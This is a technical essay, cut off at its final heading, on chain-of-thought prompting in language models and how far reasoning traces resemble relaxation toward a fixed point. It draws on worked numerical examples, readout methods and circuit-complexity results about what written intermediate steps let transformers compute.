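# Chain-of-Thought Prompting as Iterative Reasoning, and the Comparison of Reasoning Traces to Relaxation

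## Chains of thought, and what relaxation means

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. The text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought, or trace. The model performs a fixed number of computational steps per word, but everything it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can work through a long problem in stages, with each stage using the results of earlier ones. Newer systems, known as reasoning models, routinely write long traces.

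A popular comparison from physics and numerical analysis treats a reasoning trace as the path of a system settling toward a solution, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. This settling is called relaxation. The comparison is appealing because writing in steps and relaxation are both iterative, but many iterative processes do not relax.

### How a language model writes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To produce a longer text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The program may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. If Q is the question and c₁, c₂, … are the tokens of the trace, each run of the model gives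 p(cₖ | Q, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the prefix, which is the question plus the part of the trace written so far. The probability of a whole trace is the product of these probabilities.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to next-token prediction. Most current language models are transformers, which send the text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The designers choose the number of layers before training, and it is the same for easy and hard questions. A longer input requires more arithmetic, because each layer relates the tokens to one another, but the extra arithmetic is done in parallel within each layer, so the number of sequential steps in a pass does not grow.

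A computation is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. Schoolbook long addition is serial because each column's sum depends on the carry from the column to its right. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits, and models that could write a correct program often could not predict its output. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that these weaknesses were at least partly due to the fixed depth of a forward pass.

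### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues changed the task but not the network. They trained transformers to write out the steps of a calculation in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with a carry of 0, and then the answer, 86. For computer programs, the scratchpad lists each line as it is executed and the values of the variables after it runs.

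They expected the model to be able to spend as many passes as the problem required and to look back at intermediate results in the text without holding them all in its internal activations. They also hoped to limit the build-up of small errors. Each intermediate result has to be written as a definite token, so a small error in the network's internal numbers goes no further if it leaves the choice of token unchanged. If the error is large enough to change the token, however, the wrong token stays in the text.

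Nye and colleagues mostly taught their models to do this by training them on data that included the steps. Their largest model also evaluated polynomials better with a scratchpad when it had only read four worked examples in its prompt, the text a model reads before it starts to write, so extra training was not strictly necessary. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used only such examples, usually eight, and wrote the steps in everyday language. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. Theirs first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, and a sufficiently large model then follows the same pattern on a new question. They chose the name "chain of thought" over "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after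 an answer. The steps must come before the answer to affect it, because a token can influence only what comes later.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their procedure makes the loop explicit by running the model twice. The model first wrote its reasoning. They then joined the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" into one text and gave it back to the same model, which completed it with an answer. Both groups reported large gains on arithmetic word problems.

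Developers next trained models to do this by default. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one such model, traces the development from explanations in training data, through step-by-step prompts and training on model-generated rationales, to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

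DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without any human-written traces. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program rewarded a correct final answer and the proper use of tags separating reasoning from answer, and training then favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average. The reward did not depend on the quality of the steps. As training went on, traces grew longer, and the model increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over earlier work. DeepSeek's training template already instructed the model to reason before answering, and reinforcement learning shaped how long the traces became and what they contained.

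### State, rule and resting point

Research on reasoning traces already uses the language of settling. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop at chosen points along a trace, let the model finish many times from each point, and record how often each final answer comes up. They treat the resulting sequence of distributions as a trajectory. In their illustration, the answer 12 leads at first and then loses support to 18, and they ask where the support finally "settles". But an answer can settle, in the sense that it stops changing, without anything having relaxed. Relaxation is a stronger claim, and stating it requires some terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to a rule.

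An old recipe for the square root of 2, a special case of Newton's method, supplies an example for each term. Guess a number x. If x is too large then 2/x is too small, and the other way round, so take the average of the two as the next guess:

x → (x + 2/x) / 2

Chan and Corless (2018), in *A Random Walk through Experimental Maths*, used this sequence as an opening example in a first-year course on discrete dynamical systems. Starting from 1, it runs 3/2, 17/12, 577/408, or 1.5, 1.4167, 1.41422 in decimals.

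The state of a system is the information needed to work out what comes next, in this case the current value of x. The update rule turns each state into the next one, and the trajectory is the resulting sequence of states. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Setting x equal to (x + 2/x)/2 gives x² = 2, so the rule has two fixed points, √2 and −√2.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states move toward. Its basin is the region from which states move toward it. A fixed point is not always an attractor. For example, a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl stays still, but rolls away if something touches it. Both fixed points of the square-root recipe are attractors. Every positive starting guess leads to √2 and every negative one leads to −√2, while the rule fails at zero. For someone who wants the positive root, −√2 is a spurious attractor,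 which is an attractor that corresponds to a wrong answer.

An energy function, also called a Lyapunov function, is a quantity that never rises as the system updates. Chan and Corless had their students square the terms of the sequence, and the squares differ from 2 by 1, then 1/4, then 1/144, then 1/166,464. In general, the gap after a step equals the square of the old gap divided by 4x², where x is the old guess, which is why the gap closes so fast. But the gap fails as an energy function for positive guesses below about 0.63, because the first step overshoots and the gap grows before it shrinks. For example, a guess of 0.1 jumps to 10.05.

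We can avoid this problem by tracking the factor by which a guess is off. If a positive x is off by a factor r > 1, in either direction, the next guess is off by a factor (r + 1/r)/2, which is smaller than r. This factor falls from every positive start except √2 itself, where it stays at 1. But computing it requires already knowing √2, whereas we can compute x² − 2 from x alone. So whether a quantity falls at every step can depend on which one we track, and we may be able to compute one that does only if we already know the answer.

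With these terms in hand, relaxation is repeated updating that brings a state closer to a resting point, whatever nearby state it started from.

### Two calculations, each with a slip

Suppose someone using the square-root recipe writes 1.7 instead of 1.5 on the second line. Applying the rule from there gives 1.4382, 1.41441 and 1.414214. The mistake adds less than one step of work and does not affect the final result.

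*How accurate does Newton have to be?* (2023) reports a harsher version, with a random error added to every step of a Newton iteration for square roots. The runs still ended either at the computer's stored value of the root or within about one part in 10¹⁶ of it, the rounding limit of the arithmetic. The permitted size of the errors had essentially no effect on the final accuracy. This is a little less surprising given that each error was proportional to the step it disturbed, and so shrank along with the steps. Errors of constant size would leave the guess jittering around the root. The iteration also can't recover from an error that moves the guess out of the root's basin. If 1.5 is miswritten as −1.5, the same rule converges just as smoothly to −1.41421.

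Multiplying 47 by 36 step by step is also an iterative procedure, but it does not relax. The usual steps are 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1410, then 282 + 1410 = 1692. The state is the lines written so far, a rule determines what to write next, and the last line depends on the earlier ones. If the first line has 292 instead of 282, the addition preserves the error of 10 and the answer is 1702. Each different error in the first line produces a different wrong total.

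The two differ in the information each step uses. Each step of the square-root recipe compares the current guess with 2, so it computes a correction for any error present, including errors it did not make. In the multiplication, later steps use the written result of 47 × 6 without checking it again. Scratchpad addition has the same structure, since a wrong carry enters the next column unchecked. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly says that scratchpads in general preserve intermediate states for later steps to reuse but do not explicitly constrain or validate the transitions between those states.

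A careful person might divide 1702 by 36, notice that the result is not 47, and start again. That would be a different procedure, because its rule compares the result with the question. A reasoning model can write either a bare calculation or one that breaks off at "wait" and recomputes, so we have to read a trace to know which of the two examples it resembles; we can't infer this from how the model generates text.

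### Five tests of the comparison

The examples suggest five things to look for in a trace.

1. A state with an update rule. Something must play the part of x. The prefix is the obvious candidate, since with the network's weights fixed, the next-token distribution depends on nothing else. But the prefix gets longer with every token, so it never comes to rest. If anything rests, it has to be something derived from the prefix, such as the answer toward which it leads.

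2. A falling quantity. Some measure should decrease along the trace, and it should have to do with the solution. In the multiplication, the number of steps remaining falls from three to zero whether the answer is 1692 or 1702, so a mere countdown proves nothing. Where the program draws tokens at random, a fair version of the test asks for a decrease on average and tolerates an occasional rise.

3. A settling answer. The preferred answer should stop changing while the process is still running. The digits of √2 do this one after another. The product 1692 appears on the last line of its calculation and stays the same only because the calculation is over.

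4. Disturbances that die out. Change a step, let the process continue, and it should arrive where it would have arrived anyway. The guess of 1.7 passes this test and the partial product of 292 fails it.

5. Extra time that does not hurt. Further steps at √2 change nothing, so running the recipe too long wastes effort and does no other harm. If longer traces lead a model away from correct answers it had already reached, those answers were not resting points.

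A process can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010), a textbook, describes a division method due to Goldschmidt that converges as quickly as Newton's method but, unlike Newton's, is not self-correcting. To divide a by b, where b is already close to 1, the method multiplies both numbers by 2 − b, then repeats the step with the new pair. The second number approaches 1, so the first approaches the quotient. For 3 ÷ 0.8, the first number takes the values 3, 3.6, 3.744 and 3.74999, approaching the correct answer of 3.75. If an error changes 3.6 to 3.7, the next values are 3.848 and 3.8542, and the result stays at 3.8542.

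The second number gets closer to 1 at every step in both runs, and both answers settle. However, the process doesn't use the original 3 and 0.8 after the first step, and it stops changing at any pair whose second number is 1, so nothing corrects a wrong quotient. Programmers can run the early steps of Newton's method at low precision because later steps correct the errors, but a method that is not self-correcting needs full precision throughout. The two methods appear to converge equally well when undisturbed, so telling them apart requires introducing an error deliberately.

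## How written steps feed back into the model

To apply the five tests to a trace, we have to decide what its state and update rule are. The model generates each token from the prefix and then adds that token to the prefix, and this loop narrows the choices.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a model multiplying 47 by 36 has written "47 × 6 =". The network first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In each layer, attention lets each position gather information from itself and earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the result at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so later layers can still use information from earlier ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's vector at the equals sign.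 If the program samples 282, that token becomes part of the input on the next pass, like any other token.

In attention, each position produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares a position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value reaches the position that produced the query. A token's keys and values do not depend on anything written after it, so the program can compute them once and store them. It then sends only the newest token through the layers, using the stored keys and values for all earlier tokens.

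This store saves work but adds no information, since the program could rebuild it from the text. It also grows with every token. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, note that a trace of a million tokens would fill the memory of an H100, a data-centre chip, even for a small model of 1.5 billion parameters.

### A narrow channel and a wide one

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V possibilities carries at most log₂ V bits, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The vectors inside the network are far larger. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in each layer, or 131,072 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 2.1 million bits, although storage is only an upper limit on the useful information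 the vectors hold.

Later positions can read these vectors only in higher layers, because each layer makes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it. A result computed in layer 20 can therefore influence later positions only from layer 21 onward. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) describes this limitation as a layer having no access to its own previous outputs. If a calculation passes through internal vectors alone, each step that depends on the previous one must happen in a higher layer, so a 32-layer network can perform at most 32 such steps. A written token avoids this limit because it re-enters the network at the first layer and can be processed by every layer again.

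The drawback is that a token records very little. If the model gives 282 a probability of 0.7 and 292 a probability of 0.2, the program adds only the token it draws to the text, with no record of the probabilities. The internal vectors may still hold that information, but again only higher layers can use it.

There is some evidence that language models work out intermediate results while writing. Kudo and colleagues concluded this from small arithmetic problems with variables such as a and b. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested the claim and found no evidence of the intermediate value before the chain of thought, though one of its main tests was inconclusive at the positions that mattered.

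### What counts as the state

Aghajohari and colleagues spell out the usual formal account. The state sₜ is the question followed by all the tokens written so far, and the update appends one more:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ followed by cₜ₊₁

where the model's probabilities for cₜ₊₁ depend only on sₜ. This makes the process Markov, meaning that once we know the present state, knowing how it came about adds nothing. As a state, then, the prefix is complete, but because it always grows it has no fixed point.

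A trace ends when the model produces a special stop token. If we defined the finished text as a fixed point, every finished trace would qualify, including the multiplication that came out at 1702, and we would learn nothing from the term about how the model reached its answer.

The newest hidden vector looks like a better candidate because its size never changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use it as the state and write the update as

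Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + G(Sₜ, t) + ξₜ

where ξₜ is noise from sampling. The difficulty lies in the t inside G. It stands for whatever attention retrieves from the earlier text, so the history has moved out of the state and into the rule. Imagine two traces of the multiplication, one with the correct 282 and the other with 292, which both go on to write "Now add the two products." The newest vector, above the full stop, could be nearly the same in both. The sums that follow will still differ, because attention goes back to different products. And if the rule changes at every step, a vector that one step leaves alone may move at the next.

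Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, define the state more fully, as the hidden vectors of every token in a fixed-length window, where the oldest vector drops out as a new one enters. However, they analyze only the newest token's vector. They also distinguish between following the newest token's vector at one fixed layer as tokens are added and following a single token's vector up through the layers. The path through the layers is not one rule applied repeatedly either, since every layer has its own weights.

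The remaining candidates for convergence are readouts, quantities that we compute from the prefix and that have the same form whatever its length. Convergence of a readout is a weaker claim than convergence of a state. Once the square-root recipe reaches √2, later steps cannot change the value, but a readout can stay constant for a thousand tokens while the text it is computed from changes, and then change suddenly.

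### Two ways to read an answer from a prefix

The natural readout for a reasoning trace is the model's answer. An unfinished trace does not have an answer yet, so researchers obtain one in two ways.

The rollout readout lets the model finish, which is how Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues obtain their trajectories. Their formula for the probability of a final answer a averages over everything the model might write after the question Q and the first k tokens of the trace:

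pₖ(a) = Σᵣ p(r | Q, c₁, …, cₖ) · p(a | Q, c₁, …, cₖ, r)

where r runs over all possible continuations. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, track this probability for the correct answer a* alone and call it the potential, pₖ(a*). Nobody can sum over every continuation, so they sample 128 of them and count the fraction that end correctly. With that many samples, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points.

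The forced-answer readout makes the model answer at once. The program cuts the trace after token k and adds a cue:

fₖ(a) = p(a | Q, c₁, …, cₖ, cue)

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace off after each sentence and added a cue that begins "Therefore, the final answer is" and opens a box for the result. They collected 100 forced answers at each cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the same kind of cut and calls it "early exit".

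These readouts can differ widely during a long multiplication, such as 48,273 × 61,594 = 2,973,327,162. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, but that frontier models can't do five-digit ones without a chain of thought. Suppose that a model allowed to write out its steps carries out the schoolbook method correctly 98 times out of 100. Its potential is 0.98 before it writes any tokens. As it writes the five partial products, 193,092, 4,344,570, 24,136,500, 48,273,000 and 2,896,380,000, the potential rises slowly toward 1 because fewer chances for error remain. Forced answers are wrong after the question and still wrong after the third partial product. Even after the fifth, the model would have to add five large numbers without writing any working, so forced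 answers become reliable only when the sum is nearly complete.

The rollout readout for this trace was nearly settled from the beginning, while the forced-answer readout showed no answer until the last line. Neither curve shows a gradual approach to an answer. The readouts differ because rollouts include the remaining reasoning steps and forced answers skip them.

The difference affects how we interpret either curve. Bachmann and colleagues use long multiplication to illustrate that a flat potential does not mean the model could skip a step, since the step may be a necessary calculation that the model does reliably. Bogdan and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If a necessary sentence reliably appears late in the trace, forced answers stay wrong until then, which hides the contribution of earlier sentences that led to it.

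Forcing an answer also interferes with the process it measures, because the cue is part of the input. On addition problems, Dalton found that forced answers were often right immediately after the question, wrong in the middle of the trace, and right again near the end. Dalton warns against concluding that the model lost an answer it already had, because cutting off a trace halfway through a calculation can push the output toward a partial result.

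### Iteration heads

Looking inside small trained networks shows what the loop can do in practice. Cabannes and colleagues trained transformers with only two layers, and a single attention head in each, on tasks of the form

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where x₁, x₂, … are the inputs and s is a running result. (An attention head is one set of queries, keys and values.) One task was parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Given 1 0 1 1 and a marker for the end of the input, the network learns to write 1 1 0 1. Each digit is the parity so far, and the last one is the answer.

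To write the next digit, the network needs the previous state and the matching input. The previous state is the token it has just written, and it uses both heads to find the input. The head in the lower layer locates the end-of-input marker, and the distance from the marker to the current position gives the step number t. The head in the upper layer uses t to fetch xₜ, and the MLP above it computes F. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head.

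They found the pattern in the trained networks. For a given input length, the heads attended to the same positions almost regardless of the digits there, and removing the focus of either head reduced accuracy to near chance. The pattern also carries over between tasks. After training a network to copy its input, they retrained only the upper MLP on parity, and the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. But other solutions exist. Networks with shorter vectors sometimes learned variants of the pattern, and even a one-layer transformer learned to write correct parity chains.

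An iteration head returns the state to the model, and the same circuit can preserve or erase an error in that state, depending on F. In parity, one wrong digit flips all the digits after it, and the error reaches the answer. In copying, F ignores the previous state, so an error lasts for a single token. A third task multiplies the state by the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. An error then survives until an input is 0, which makes the next state 1 regardless of the previous state. With random inputs, an error in the first of 32 states would reach the last about 5% of the time, assuming that the network computes F correctly. Even when the circuit erases errors, the states do not settle, because each new input changes them.

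### Gradient descent written out as a trace

In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) describe a trace that really does relax. The question consists of n examples, each pairing a list of d numbers, xⱼ, with a single number yⱼ. A hidden list of weights w* connects them through yⱼ = w*·xⱼ, and the task is to find w*. Gradient descent starts from w₀ = 0 and repeatedly moves the guess in the direction that reduces its error on the examples most steeply:

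wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (η/n) Σⱼ (wₖ·xⱼ − yⱼ) xⱼ

where η sets the size of the step.

They proved that a one-layer transformer that has to answer immediately can do no better than a single step of gradient descent, which leaves a sizeable error unless the examples greatly outnumber the weights. If it can first write w₁, w₂ and so on into its context, each turn of the loop can perform one more step. The number of steps needed for a near-exact answer then grows only with the logarithm of d.

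A single weight shows this behaviour most simply. Let the true weight be 5, let the squares of the inputs average 1, and let η = 0.4, the value in their experiments. The guesses are 0, 2, 3.2, 3.92 and 4.35, and each step closes 40% of the remaining gap. If something changes 3.2 to 4.2, the next two guesses are 4.52 and 4.71 instead of 3.92 and 4.35, so the disturbance shrinks from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.36.

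With many weights the error after k steps is

wₖ − w* = −(I − ηS)ᵏ w*

where I is the identity matrix and S is the average of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the examples. Along each principal direction of S, a step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the mean square of the inputs in that direction. The error therefore shrinks in every direction as long as ηλ stays between 0 and 2. Huang and colleagues also proved that the trained network handles inputs distributed differently from its training data, and the condition they impose is this same range with a margin at both ends.

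During training, the network was always given correct previous guesses, whereas in use it has to continue from its own. Its small errors could have accumulated or grown exponentially, but they provably add up to a convergent series, so the final guess can still be very accurate.

This trace passes all five tests:

- Each step uses the examples and the latest guess and ignores the older guesses, so the effective state has a fixed size even though the text keeps growing.
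- The average squared error on the examples falls at every step, and we can compute it without knowing w*.
- The guess settles at w*.
- Disturbances shrink, because every step consults the original examples again, just as the square-root recipe keeps returning to 2.
- The network can run for more steps than it saw in training, which makes the estimate better.

This network is very different from a language model, however. It has one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention, and it learned relaxation because its training data consisted of gradient-descent steps. Its "tokens" are lists of real numbers that return to the input at full precision, so the feedback isn't limited to one sampled word at a time. The loop can carry out relaxation, but this result gives us little reason to expect it from a model trained on ordinary text.

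### Carrying over a fixed amount of text

In that network, the old guesses remain in the context, unused. Delethink, a method from Aghajohari and colleagues, deletes old text instead. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. When a chunk is full, the program opens a fresh context with the question, the first hundred tokens of the trace (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 or so tokens. It also clears the stored keys and values, because the model computed them while the deleted text was still in the context. The model then writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

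At each boundary, the state is now a text of limited length. At 17 bits per token, the carried-over tokens hold at most about 68,000 bits, roughly 3% of the storage Olmo-3-7B uses for the internal vectors of a single token.

Delethink was designed to save computation. In an ordinary trace, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the trace's length. With Delethink, it grows in proportion to the length. For traces averaging around 95,000 tokens, training would take an estimated 27 months on one H100 with ordinary traces and 7 months with Delethink.

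Losing the old text did little harm. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat the same model trained with a full, growing trace and an equal budget of 24,000 tokens. Some larger models worked this way without any extra training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion parameters, solved 161 of the PhD-level science questions in the GPQA-Diamond test, compared with 159 when it kept all its earlier text.

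Crosswords were harder because the model has to retain every word it has already found through each deletion. On 7 × 7 grids, results were broadly comparable to those with a full trace, but on 14 × 14 grids they were worse. Very small chunks also hurt performance. A version trained with 2,000-token chunks improved steadily but stayed behind the others.

Li and colleagues propose a related method, Halo, which replaces the accumulated reasoning with a summary and restarts from the summary and the question. Halo does this only when a running measure of how widely the model's attention is spread crosses a threshold.

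A fixed point becomes possible once the state has a limited size. A model under Delethink could repeat exactly the 4,000 tokens it had just been given, and with greedy decoding it would then do the same in every later chunk. But it would never reach an answer, and training rewards only correct answers within the budget. A successful run carries forward unfinished work, which has to keep changing until the answer appears.

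## What extra steps let a model compute and learn

A 32-layer network can carry out at most 32 dependent steps in one pass, but we can't tell from this limit alone which problems need more. People add a long column of numbers one at a time, for example, but a network can add pairs of numbers side by side, then pairs of those sums, and finish in far fewer rounds. Theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates to find the problems that can't be rearranged this way.

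### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit takes in bits and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time the circuit takes if each gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n requires a family of circuits, one per length.

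TC⁰ is the class of problems that such families can solve with all four kinds of gate when the depth stays constant as n grows and the size grows no faster than some power of n. AND, OR and majority gates may have any number of inputs. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but without majority gates.

Adding majority gates lets constant-depth circuits compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), which AC⁰ circuits provably can't do. Feeding extra constant bits into a majority gate makes it test whether at least k of the real inputs are 1. A circuit can run this test for every k at once. For each odd k, it then checks whether "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and an OR gate combines the results. The depth is the same for ten bits as for a million. TC⁰ circuits can also sort, multiply and divide whole numbers.

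Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their August survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, why a single forward pass falls inside TC⁰. The number of layers is fixed, and each layer's arithmetic consists of the MLP and attention's comparisons and averages over up to n positions. If the network stores each number in about log n bits, roughly enough to write down a position in the input, constant-depth circuits can do all of this arithmetic, although averaging n numbers requires majority gates. Joining the layers' circuits gives one circuit of constant depth. If the number of bits stays constant as n grows, the network can't average evenly over long inputs, and a pass falls inside AC⁰.

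These limits apply only when input length is unbounded, because a large enough network could in principle store the answer to every input up to a fixed length.

### What a given number of steps adds

Most of the main results for models that write intermediate steps come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The table gives each result up to constant factors. Width is the number of entries in each internal vector.

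| Steps written | Bits per number | Width | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or log n | constant | up to polynomial in n | only problems in AC⁰ |
| none, or log n | log n | up to polynomial in n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| n | log n | fixed | all regular languages, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| polynomial in n | log n | fixed | exactly the problems in P |
| T | constant | log n | anything a circuit with T gates can compute |

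Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve while reading the input once. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the first two rows, log n steps do not lift these limits, because such a short trace has few possible versions. With two symbols and 10 steps, there are only 1,024 possible traces, about as many as there are symbols in an input of length 1,000. A circuit can check all of them at once, find the one that agrees with the network's output at every step, and read the answer from it. Li and colleagues used this argument to tighten a bound by Merrill and Sabharwal, who had not found any concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

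For longer traces, Merrill and Sabharwal compared the model with a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A trace of t steps can reproduce t steps of the machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a trace of t steps in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Together, these results imply that when t can be any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. Only the first result assumes that attention splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions, that each position attends only to earlier ones, and that the network uses a slightly generalized form of normalization.

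The Turing machine's tape does not fit inside the network, so the trace has to replace it. Each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then.

Attention computes averages, not sums, so position 3 appears as 3/10 at step 10 but as 3/20 at step 20, and the two do not match. For a position x at step i, Merrill and Sabharwal's network keeps 1/i as well as x/i and rescales the pair (x/i, 1/i) to a standard length. The result depends only on x, so a query for position 3 matches every key for position 3. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trace for ordinary softmax attention that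 restates the head positions in binary at regular intervals. This bookkeeping takes up slightly more than half of the trace.

In Li and colleagues' construction, the model evaluates a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. For the circuit "x₂ and not x₁", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it first writes the output of the NOT gate, 1, and then the output of the AND gate, also 1. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches the inputs and the MLP computes the gate. Because later steps can read each output as a token, the circuit can be of any depth. But the position vectors contain the circuit, so each input length needs its own network, whereas in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction a single network handles all lengths.

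### Shuffling five cups

Five numbered cups stand in a row, and a list gives instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is a permutation written as five digits, and each digit gives the old position of the cup that moves into that digit's place. For example, 21354 swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and the cups in positions 4 and 5. The task is to decide whether following the whole list returns every cup to its starting position.

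| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | 12345 |
| 23145 | 23145 |
| 12543 | 23541 |
| 21354 | 32514 |
| 51234 | 43251 |

A model that writes out the right-hand column needs only the latest row and the next instruction at each step, and an iteration head can fetch both. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible instructions, so a lookup table with 14,400 entries covers every case. A list of a thousand permutations takes a thousand steps, all equally easy.

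A network that can't write out intermediate steps could combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand permutations and 20 for a million. Each round depends on the one before, so with a fixed number of layers the method works only for sequences up to a certain length.

The problem has shortcuts when there are fewer than five cups. Two cups are in their original order if the number of swaps is even, so the problem is parity. With three or four cups, the order of the instructions matters, but the problem still breaks down into a fixed number of counting problems. This decomposition fails with five cups. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n.

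Barrington's proof represents logic circuits as sequences of shuffles. There are shuffles a and b of five cups such that doing a, doing b, undoing a and undoing b moves every cup. The sequence can be made to depend on two bits by including a and its reversal only if the first bit is 1, and b and its reversal only if the second is 1. If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel and the cups end where they began, so the sequence computes AND. Nesting such sequences encodes any logarithmic-depth circuit as a polynomial-length list of shuffles, though this fails with four or fewer cups because deeply nested sequences leave every cup in place. A constant-depth threshold (TC⁰) circuit that could track five cups would therefore solve every problem in NC¹. That would make the two classes equal, which most theorists believe is false.

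Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Networks that didn't write intermediate results mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks that learned to write them could solve it. The intermediate results also provide more training labels, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same results without feeding them back as input, and those networks did not solve the task well.

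*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports similar results on this family of problems. Small transformers with a chain answered correctly at every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Without a chain, they failed once the input outgrew their depth. Open-weight reasoning models, given the problems in words, also fell back to the baseline without their chains, and a chain of bounded length helped them less as the lists grew. The paper also proves that a chain that raises accuracy above what shallow circuits can achieve must contain tokens that build on one another, and that the number of these steps must grow with the input.

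### Which limits are proved

At constant precision, written steps strictly increase what a model can compute, and proving this requires no conjecture. A single pass can compute only functions in AC⁰, which excludes parity, while n written steps are enough for both parity and the cups problem.

With log n bits of precision, the claim that one pass can't solve the five-cup problem depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The claim that one pass can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links depends on similar conjectures. Even the general claim that polynomially many steps help at this precision requires TC⁰ ≠ P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open problem in August 2026.

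AI systems have since proved a series of long-open results in complexity theory, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have proved that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. November's proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it does not imply the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits and provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Widely accepted conjectures can also turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis was widely accepted before it was refuted by an algorithm mentioned in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

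### How short a trace can be

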